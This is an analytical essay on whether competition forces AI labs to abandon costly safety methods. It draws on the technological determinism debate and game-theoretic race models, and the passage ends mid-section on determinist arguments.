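# Does competition force AI labs to drop costly safety methods? The question tested against the technological determinism debate

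## The question and the ideas behind it

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, rewrote its policy for managing catastrophic risks, citing its competitors' conduct as the main reason. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

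The reasoning follows a common argument about AI, that a lab that pays for expensive safety work will fall behind labs that do not and must eventually give the work up. Anthropic offered the reasoning as a forecast, adding that the situation "has not yet arisen". Whether the forecast is a good one depends on which technologies and practices survive competition, and why. Scholars were debating that question long before AI labs existed, mostly under the heading of technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

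### Labs and their safety methods

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The boundary is loose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. So on any sensible reading, a lab three months behind the leader is still at the frontier, and one three years behind is not.

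A costly safety method is a practice that lowers the risk from an AI system but requires its developer to give up money, computing power, time or capability. Labs test models before release, partly by red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do something harmful. They run misuse filters, which check requests and answers and block those that would help someone make, say, a biological weapon. They monitor use by customers and by AI systems working inside the company. They spend on security, above all to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, because a thief who copies them has the model. They can also delay training or release until they understand a system better or can guard it properly. Anthropic's policy includes all of these in some form.

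### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A safety method costs the lab that uses it something.
2. Rival labs can leave the method out and so escape the cost.
3. A lab that leaves it out gains: it releases sooner, charges less or offers a more capable model.
4. Gains of this kind decide which labs stay at the frontier.

If all four hold, labs either drop the method or drop out.

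It seems hard to deny that safety costs something. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But the cost varies widely. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its current safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological misuse, on its own and at "reasonable costs", but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action.

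The remaining premises can fail more easily. Rivals can avoid the cost of a safety method only until a law, an insurer or a big customer requires it of every lab. Dropping the method brings no gain if buyers will pay for safety, or if the careless lab has to pay for its accidents. The strongest assumption is that the gain determines which labs survive, and people who make the argument often leave it unstated. Chips, capital and research talent also determine who stays at the frontier, so a small saving on safety may make little difference. A saving of six weeks may still matter when rivals are a few months apart.

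The word "must" here means "must, if it wants to stay at the frontier", because a lab can keep the filter despite competition and accept decline. Anthropic also argues that the world would be worse off if careful labs fell behind. That is a judgement about what a lab ought to do, and someone could accept all four premises and still reject it.

Writers on AI safety usually call the cost of safety methods the alignment tax. An AI system is aligned, roughly in the sense used in *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), when it is trying to do what people want. The alignment tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of a safe system compared with the best unsafe alternative. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides money, the tax includes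 developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax*. Because the comparison is with the best unsafe system available at the time, not with last year's model, a lab's products can improve every year and still carry an alignment tax.

According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, or doing research to reduce it. These approaches target different premises of the argument that competition forces labs to drop safety methods. If research eliminated the tax, a rival would gain nothing by dropping those methods. Coordination would leave the tax in place but stop developers from avoiding it.

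A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others have lowered theirs or may do so. A lab that drops a test because the test never found anything is not in such a race, even if its rivals drop the same test in the same month. Anthropic calls the opposite process, in which competitors have reasons to strengthen their safeguards, a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a race to the top can counteract it through recruitment. Candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has a stake in this claim, but if he is right,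 a lab can give up a noticeable amount of revenue or lead and still be among the leaders.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who make the argument may mean one of two things. The strong claim is that no lab can keep a costly safety method and remain at the frontier. The weak claim is that competition leads labs to keep less safety than would be best for society.

The strong claim is universal, so one lab that keeps one costly method for years and stays near the lead refutes it as worded. A defender can reply that the method cost too little to matter or that the period was too short. That reply is partly fair, but it changes the claim to one about methods above a certain cost, and the defender must then say what that cost is.

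No such counterexample refutes the weak claim, because a lab may drop nothing and still not adopt safeguards that it would adopt if its rivals did. Part of the reason is the same one economists give for pollution. The lab bears the whole cost of a safeguard, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay the lab nothing. A monopolist would also neglect those people, so this part of the shortfall in safeguards doesn't depend on competition. The weak claim is about any further shortfall that competition causes.

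Testing the weak claim is harder, because it requires some idea of how much safety would be best, and informed people disagree sharply about the risks. One partial indicator is what a lab says it would do only if other labs did the same. Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans separately from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing safeguards. That combination fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

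### One lab, the industry, the long run

The answer also depends on whether one looks at a single lab's decision to keep or drop a method, the industry's practice (what most frontier labs do in a given year), or the outcome over decades, after companies have come and gone and the law has changed.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Five labs each hold every finished model back for eight weeks so that outsiders can test it. Lab A loses a large contract to a rival with an earlier release and drops the hold. The other four keep it because the banks that buy from them ask for the test reports, so the industry's practice hardly changes. Six years later, a newcomer that never held anything back has taken half the market. Two of the four have closed, and the other two give in to the pressure and drop the hold, so no lab in the industry uses it any more. Then a model that no outsider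 had tested causes a disaster, and the legislature makes the eight-week hold compulsory. Twenty years after the start, every lab observes it, including Lab A.

Someone who studied only Lab A in the first year would conclude that competition eliminates the method, while someone who surveyed the whole industry that year would conclude that it does not. Someone who arrived in year twenty might not see why anyone had worried. The two labs that closed never decided to drop the method. An industry can lose a practice without any company deciding to abandon it, if the companies that follow it shrink while others grow.

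Scholars of technology have met the same difficulty, as Allan Dafoe described in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He said that researchers who examine individual decisions tend to conclude that people's ideas and choices mattered, while those who examine long stretches of history tend to reach more deterministic conclusions. He thinks each group may be right about the scale it studies.

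### The debate over technological determinism

The modern debate began with Karl Marx's remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Taken literally, this means that a society's machines determine its social order.

The economist Robert Heilbroner tested the remark in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), asking whether productive machines arrive in a fixed order and whether a given stage of technology imposes a particular social order. He gave a guarded yes to both, and borrowed William James's phrase "soft determinism" to describe his view of the machine's influence on social relations. He also thought the problem belonged to a particular period, when markets largely governed the spread of new techniques and public control of technology was still rudimentary.

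Others in those decades went further. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", a system that people merely serve. The French thinker Jacques Ellul used *la technique* to mean the rule of whatever is most functional. In Dafoe's paraphrase, people do choose, but under pressure from the demands of their situation. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, described technology as autonomous.

In the 1980s a newer generation of sociologists and historians turned against such talk. Their position, social constructivism, is that social groups decide what counts as a working or efficient technology. They studied single inventions in detail, including the bicycle, and found rival designs, dead ends, and people who did not yet know what the invention would become. They found that people, not "technology", made the decisions. Much of this work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the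 field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Scholars in STS came to use "determinist" mainly as a criticism. Dafoe started his doctorate at Cornell, in one of the field's prominent departments, hoping to explain large historical trends. He recalls being told that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), co-edited by Leo Marx, reviews the argument in thirteen essays and includes Heilbroner's article. According to the publisher's description, historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally see them as social products that can be democratically controlled. Dafoe has since tried to give determinism a stronger basis by arguing that military and economic competition makes societies adopt what works.

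### Why an argument about mills bears on AI labs

Both disputes are about whether efficiency determines which methods are adopted. A technological determinist expects more productive mills to spread, whatever people think of factory life. Pessimists about AI labs make the same prediction for cheaper and faster ways of building models, such as dropping a filter or shortening a test, even when people worry about the risk. If efficiency usually determines adoption, the strong claim that competition forces labs to drop costly safety methods is fairly plausible before anyone has examined a lab, but if it seldom does, the claim needs evidence of its own.

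Constructivists often ask for whom a technology is efficient, and the question also applies to AI safety methods. A programmer who wants quick answers may see a safety filter as a defect, while a hospital may refuse to buy the model without it because, for the hospital, the filter is part of what makes the product work.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that constructivists were reacting to people who adopted harmful technologies and then excused themselves by saying competition left them no choice. Dafoe agreed that critics often make this point, lately about AI too, but replied that people who want to change history need a realistic view of what they can change. An AI lab that blames its rivals for a weaker safety policy may be right. But because it also has an obvious interest in saying so, its conduct is better evidence than its explanations.

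The determinism debate does not fit the question about AI labs perfectly. Historians of technology have mostly asked why societies took up new machines, whereas the worry about labs is largely that they will stop doing something they already do. The historians' cases also run over decades or centuries, while Anthropic published the first safety framework of the present kind only in September 2023. Apart from Dafoe, few of the theorists wrote about AI labs. Most of the predictions about labs in the following sections are therefore derived from theories about mills, bicycles and power grids, and if a prediction fails, the derivation may be wrong rather than the theory.

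## How a race can push safety down

The four premises leave open how much safety a lab under pressure would give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small game-theory model to calculate this. The model makes a strong case for pessimism because safety falls even though no team in it is reckless by nature or would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### The model

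In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could build such AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each team picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the top score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

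A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even when the labs' staff like each other, for example when a lab expects to go out of business if a rival wins.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety because it would win anyway. All the danger therefore comes from competition, which is the part of the safety shortfall the weak claim addresses.

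Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*.

1. The leader picks a safety level *s*. If the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions. It needs a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and winning at that level is worth just under *s* − *D*.
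3. Undercutting therefore pays when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would expect a payoff of 0.3 from losing. It could get almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4 and winning, so it would do that. When the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to overtake. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. A lead of 0.5 or more eliminates the risk.

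Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula in two sentences of reasoning, but they leave out that *D*/*e* is the most safety the leader can keep and that worse outcomes can also be stable. If the runner-up panics and drops every precaution, the leader has to go down to *s* = *D* to stay ahead, and neither team can then do better by changing course alone. In the example, this raises the risk from 60%, the best case, to 80%.

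Total safety lowers the score by exactly one point, so *D* is the lead as a fraction of what total safety would take. If total safety takes a year and the leader is three months ahead, *D* is 0.25. If it takes three months, *D* is 1 and the lead covers all of it. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart, but how much safety that lead allows also depends on the alignment tax.

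### More teams, and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. They compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. The percentages below come from putting an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 3 into their formulas.

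| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

Adding more teams to the race reduces safety mainly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Information about where the teams stand can also reduce safety, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to cut precautions, while a team without that information has to act on the average case.

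Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take big risks, and weak teams rarely win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When enmity and maximum capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that extra competitors raise the risk, but for a different reason. In its economic model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though the expected value of winning is negative. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the University of Chicago's public policy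 school (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can improve safety in the model.

### What counts as safety

Dafoe has pointed out that "safety" in these models means only the precautions that don't also help a developer win. If customers refuse to buy an AI model that leaks their data, preventing leaks is part of competing, and tougher competition should produce more of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets this result for firms that build products on another company's model. Competition generally makes them invest more in preventing errors than would maximise the industry's profit. The company supplying the model may still invest too little, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The race argument is about precautions that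 don't help a developer win, such as tests for dangers that no customer would notice.

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a little more effort raises a developer's chance of winning. It is zero in a lottery and close to zero for a lab too far ahead or behind for effort to matter, but it can be very high between close rivals. As pressure rises, some competitors can't keep up and drop out. Those that stay put more into winning and less into everything else they value, including safety work that doesn't help them win. This can happen even when a developer endangers only itself, much as bidders in an auction where losers also pay can waste money competing for the prize. The problem is worse when the danger extends to outsiders.

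The Armstrong model fixes the number of teams, so none drops out. This is a serious gap for the strong claim, because the lab that can't keep up might be the careful one. Dafoe's broader theory, military-economic adaptationism, relies heavily on that kind of elimination.

His definition of safety could also make it impossible to test whether competition erodes safety. If every precaution that survives competition counts as part of performance, the claim is true by definition. Anyone testing it has to decide beforehand which methods count as safety rather than performance. Evaluations for catastrophic misuse probably mostly count as safety. Protection of model weights is harder to classify, because a lab also has commercial reasons to prevent theft.

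Even for the remainder, assuming that each point of safety always takes one point off the score is a simplification. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when computing power gets cheaper, safety can rise or fall, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. Making safety easier to achieve may not help much either. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Dafoe and others of the tradeoff between safety and performance. In one scenario, researchers find a way to make AI safer and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. A developer that can reach its old level of safety with fewer resources may put the rest into performance. In the Armstrong model, lowering the alignment tax always helps a leader that isn't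 yet fully safe, so whether research on the tax helps depends partly on which model is closer to the truth.

### Luck and second prizes

In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. Decisiveness is the paper's term for how reliably a better performance wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When the outcome is nearly random, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states keep their safety measures.

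Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. The warning against too much information therefore holds mainly where small leads decide who wins.

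Rivals can also hold back without an agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

For commercial labs, the single prize is probably the least realistic assumption. Several labs sell models at once, and a lab that loses the lead may regain it within months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a finish line. Close rivals still have a reason to hurry if being first brings a real advantage, but it may not, because companies that arrive later can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

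Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyze a case in which two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it and release later, and being first brings a larger share of the market but not all of it. When the chance that the product is unsafe is fairly low, both may release too early. When the chance is higher, competition can also produce too much caution, with too few firms releasing early because each would like to learn from the other's experience. When it is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would have chosen together. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period with no further harm, so it gives little reassurance about irreversible accidents.

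### When carelessness is expensive

In the Armstrong model, the only penalty for carelessness is the disaster, which hurts every team equally. Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that affects only them. Safe developers take precautions that slow them down and reduce their payoffs. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful behaviour spreads, as in biological evolution.

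Whether developers stay safe depends on how much faster they could go by being unsafe and how likely that is to cause a setback. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives thresholds for the case where unsafe developers are twice as fast. Safe behaviour spreads only when the chance of a setback is above about 83%. Between 50% and 83%, developers would do better as a group if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Below 50%, developers do better as a group by being unsafe, though this is not necessarily better for the public.

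Accidents alone seem unlikely to create an 83% chance of ruin. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds another penalty. With some probability, buyers find out that a developer ignored safety and refuse its products, so it earns nothing in that round. A regulator or a well-informed buyer could therefore protect safe developers before an accident happens.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, and its payoffs show why restraint is hard to sustain. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Before setbacks, a player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent earns 121.6 and leaves the opponent with 5.4, while two unsafe players earn 68 each. If players must stick to one policy throughout, being unsafe is the only stable outcome when the risk of losing everything is below about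 52%. Above about 92%, only being safe is stable. Between those levels, either outcome can last once both players have settled into it. When people played the game, falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

### When rivals can respond

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety once, whereas real labs release models several times a year and watch each other. A lab that cuts a safeguard may therefore provoke its rivals to do the same.

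Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, a permanent race is not stable, and the firms can hold development to a safe pace. In the middle range, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Each can keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and race forever if the other speeds up.

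Even a small gain can be enough to make the leader race. In one of their examples from the middle range, the rival never slows down, and a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader still races, though both would have been better off if the rival had also been willing to slow down.

Armstrong and colleagues found that seeing a rival clearly is usually dangerous because it reveals how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other, it also lets them catch cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models secret before releasing them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, and in the middle range this can make restraint impossible.

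One lab's restraint can influence the others, though it is unclear by how much. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals only partly match one lab's slowdown, so a rule binding everyone achieves much more. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

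Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that labs would choose that speed. Because his model assumes that labs race this hard, it cannot show that they do, only how much a common rule would be worth if they did.

### Conditions for cooperation

The main reply to the race argument is that labs and governments can change the incentives behind the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each expects to do better by abandoning it. They ask what would make it rational for a company to keep its precautions.

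Let *p* be the chance, in the company's opinion, that its rival will keep its own precautions. There are four possible outcomes: both keep them (worth *a* to the company), only the company does (*b*), only the rival does (*c*), or neither does (*d*). Keeping them is rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions for cooperation, which follow from this. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from mutual restraint (*a*), lose less when only they are careful (*b*), gain less when only they are careless (*c*), and lose more when everyone is careless (*d*).

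If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have the invented values 3, 0, 4 and 1, cutting precautions is the better choice however much the company trusts its rival. Now suppose the company is no more virtuous than before, but buyers or courts punish a company that cuts them alone, so that *c* falls from 4 to 2. Keeping the precautions becomes rational as soon as the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If customers also stay fairly loyal to a company that is careful alone, so that *b* rises to 0.5, anything above a one-in-three chance is enough.

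The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for the company that causes them. The paper argues that these forces are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, harm often falls on people who aren't customers, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company could pay for. Cooperation is also harder when competitors are close, because one can take the lead by cheating only a little.

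So the reply refutes the idea that the equilibrium is unavoidable, but not the model itself. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that teams could build trust, merge or agree to depart from the equilibrium. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a remaining practical difficulty. Their model has only two choices, cooperate or defect, while a real lab can shorten a test by a week and leave its rivals unsure whether it has defected.

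### What follows for the two claims

In the model, a lone team would choose total safety, but a leader with a close enough rival chooses less, so the weak claim follows almost directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a similar but more cautious view, saying that careful companies may be at a competitive disadvantage.

The model supports the strong claim only in extreme cases. The leader's safety falls to zero if its lead is exactly zero, or if skill counts for almost nothing and recklessness decides the race. Otherwise, the leader keeps some precautions and still wins. This is weak reassurance, since a leader with a safety level of 0.1 still runs a 90% risk of disaster. A defender of the strong claim could reply that leads tend to disappear as rivals copy each other, which would push safety towards zero over time. This is possible, but it is an extra claim about how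 technology spreads that isn't part of the model.

The model predicts that actual labs will cut safety more as leads narrow. When a rival catches up, a lab would weaken the precautions that don't help it compete, and it could restore them if it pulled away again. Labs just behind the leader would be less careful than the leader, since taking less care is how they threaten to overtake it. The size of a lead matters relative to the cost of the method, so labs would drop expensive methods before cheap ones.

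Another prediction is that labs will cut safety more as the number of serious competitors grows, and less when some merge or leave. More of the later models support this prediction than any other, though a newcomer far behind the leaders should make little difference.

Finally, the Armstrong model predicts that labs will cut more safeguards as their rivals become easier to observe, for example through leaks, public tests of new AI models or announced release dates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can hold back because they would see a rival break away. If labs keep or strengthen their safeguards when they have clearer information about rivals, that would count against the Armstrong model and in favour of Fudenberg and Koh's.

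## The determinist case that competition decides what survives

The race models describe how careful each lab in a given set would choose to be. Determinists ask what remains after many rounds of competition, whatever anyone chose along the way. If they are right, costly safety methods could disappear without any lab deciding to drop them. Determinists claim that inventions arrive in a roughly fixed order and that competition then makes everyone adopt them. People often treat these two claims as one. Only the claim about competition bears directly on safety methods, but the claim about order gives determinism much of its appeal.

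### A fixed order of inventions

Heilbroner believed the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill because the technical conquest of nature has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggested to him that they work along a common frontier of knowledge. Big leaps are rare. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

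He admitted that this was not proof, and looked for deeper reasons why inventions should come in order. One is that people can't apply knowledge they don't have, and another is that they can't build machines whose parts their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a toy steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work cheaply needs large, accurate iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a similar account of AI. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have found those ideas anyway.

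Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes a project to place all major innovations on a timeline and show the connections between them. Revolvers turned out to date from the 1500s, about three centuries before they became common weapons. Guns still came first, so the sequence holds, but an invention can long precede its general use. Heilbroner allowed for such gaps. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts in France and England, but the system didn't catch on because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

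However, we can infer little about safety from the order of inventions. Dafoe gives the example of seat belts, which didn't depend on the combustion engine. Inventors could have had them ready for the first cars, but drivers waited decades for them. A fixed order means that some inventions can't come before others, but it doesn't guarantee that people will build something as soon as they can. Simultaneous discoveries can't show that they will, because these cases include only things that people did discover.

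Heilbroner's remarks on the market are closer to the question about labs. Earlier societies could leave a useful technique unused for centuries. Under markets, he argued, technical change began to feel like an impersonal force, which he later called an economic force field. Businesses seeking the most profit respond to a cheaper machine in much the same way, as iron filings line up around a magnet, so technical change is more predictable under capitalism than it was before.

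A field of this kind depends on institutions. Heilbroner thought the belief in laissez-faire had kept governments from softening the effects of new machines, and in 1967 he expected markets to lose ground to deliberate control. The following decades brought deregulation instead. But if he was right about the cause, a law that changes what is profitable also changes what every business does.

### Dafoe's version

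Dafoe set out his theory in a 2015 article, where he also sorted the different claims that people call determinism. People who make these claims all see technology as more independent, or as having more power over society, than constructivists do, but the claims have quite different implications for AI labs.

The argument that competition will eliminate costly safety methods needs a pressure that keeps pushing different groups towards the same practices. Other determinist claims are about different things. Some are about politics built into objects. The planners of the Paris boulevards made them straight partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Somebody chose that design, so a lab could equally choose to build safety in. Other claims are about unintended consequences. Winner thought societies might drift from one surprise to the next, and if so, nobody can predict whether safety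 methods will survive. Claims about momentum concern systems that become hard to change once people have invested in them.

Dafoe also asked when each side is right, and thought the scale of analysis mattered most. He compared the determinist to someone who notices that high tides follow the Moon, while colleagues study how wind and falling stones make waves. The colleagues are right about waves, but they would be wrong to dismiss the link between the Moon and the tides just because nobody has yet explained how the Moon could move water. Still, the lack of a mechanism is a problem for the person who believes in the Moon's influence. Determinists had the same problem with long-term historical trends, and Dafoe offered military-economic adaptationism as the missing mechanism.

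1. Groups live and produce in different ways. Their reasons may be religion, taste, fear or accident.
2. Every group needs resources to keep its way of life going, and more if it wants to spread it.
3. Some technologies and forms of organisation bring a group more wealth or military strength, which it can use to take resources or customers from others.
4. The others then copy the stronger group or lose resources to it.
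5. After enough rounds, most of the surviving groups use the more competitive practice, whether or not anyone likes it.

Dafoe argues that competition pushes people to use the options technology creates. This is a reply to critics of determinism, who used to say that technology only creates options and people decide whether to use them.

For AI labs, the variation might be that some delay releasing models for outside testing and others don't. The resources they compete for are chips, capital, customers and researchers. If the careful labs lose enough of these by delaying, they either stop delaying or shrink, and either way the practice disappears from the industry.

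### What the mechanism does and does not need

Competition can select the most efficient practice even when nobody is trying to find it. A firm can adopt a good method by luck, or copy a successful rival without understanding why it succeeds. Companies can also anticipate the pressure and drop a practice because they expect to lose money by keeping it, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. Dafoe calls this anticipation vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation.

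Competition can change behaviour even when bankruptcies and wars are rare, because people act on the expectation of losing. Acting on expectations also makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. If a lab drops a safeguard because its managers expect to fall behind, a determinist will attribute the decision to competition and a constructivist will attribute it to a belief about competition. The two explanations differ over what happens to a lab that keeps the safeguard. If it does just as well, managers at the other labs were wrong about the pressure.

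The theory doesn't need a single best design either. Several designs may be good enough to survive, and competition may not favour one over another. Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a broader one in which many pressures, including culture and people's preferences, select among technologies. He puts these two at lower levels, with military and economic competition above them and the natural environment at the top, since a civilisation can defeat all its neighbours and still exhaust its land.

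Selection at the top level is a problem for anyone who hopes that accidents will teach an AI industry to be careful. Other labs can learn from a disaster that ruins one careless lab, but if carelessness destroys the whole industry, or much else besides, selection against it comes too late to help anyone.

Dafoe concedes that military pressure is also weaker than it used to be. Wiblin pointed out that Britain doesn't plan its cities around the risk of invasion. Military pressure may also take a long time to arrive. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers affect military strength broadly but with a delay, partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. If AI follows that pattern, commercial competition will shape a lab's testing policy long before military competition does, though AI could affect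 military strength sooner than those technologies did.

Dafoe's British example, taken from Hughes's history of electricity, shows how long a less efficient arrangement can last, even in a rich trading country. Local power stations suited a British preference for local control and persisted until the extra cost became excessive and the country adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, although in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid.

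The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks it quite likely that Darwinian ideas apply to society in some form, but denies that social scientists must therefore change their practices substantially. Similarly, even if selection operates among AI labs, we need further evidence to know which of their practices selection will remove.

### The stream and the valley

The boldest recent statement of determinism comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, the company's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can ban some technologies and promote others, but these barriers only delay the water. The founders conclude that AI agents that replace workers entirely will come, since these agents will be much more useful than tools that assist workers, and that the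 only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

Determinists say people discover the "tech tree", the branching order in which one invention makes others possible, rather than design it. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials when they met.

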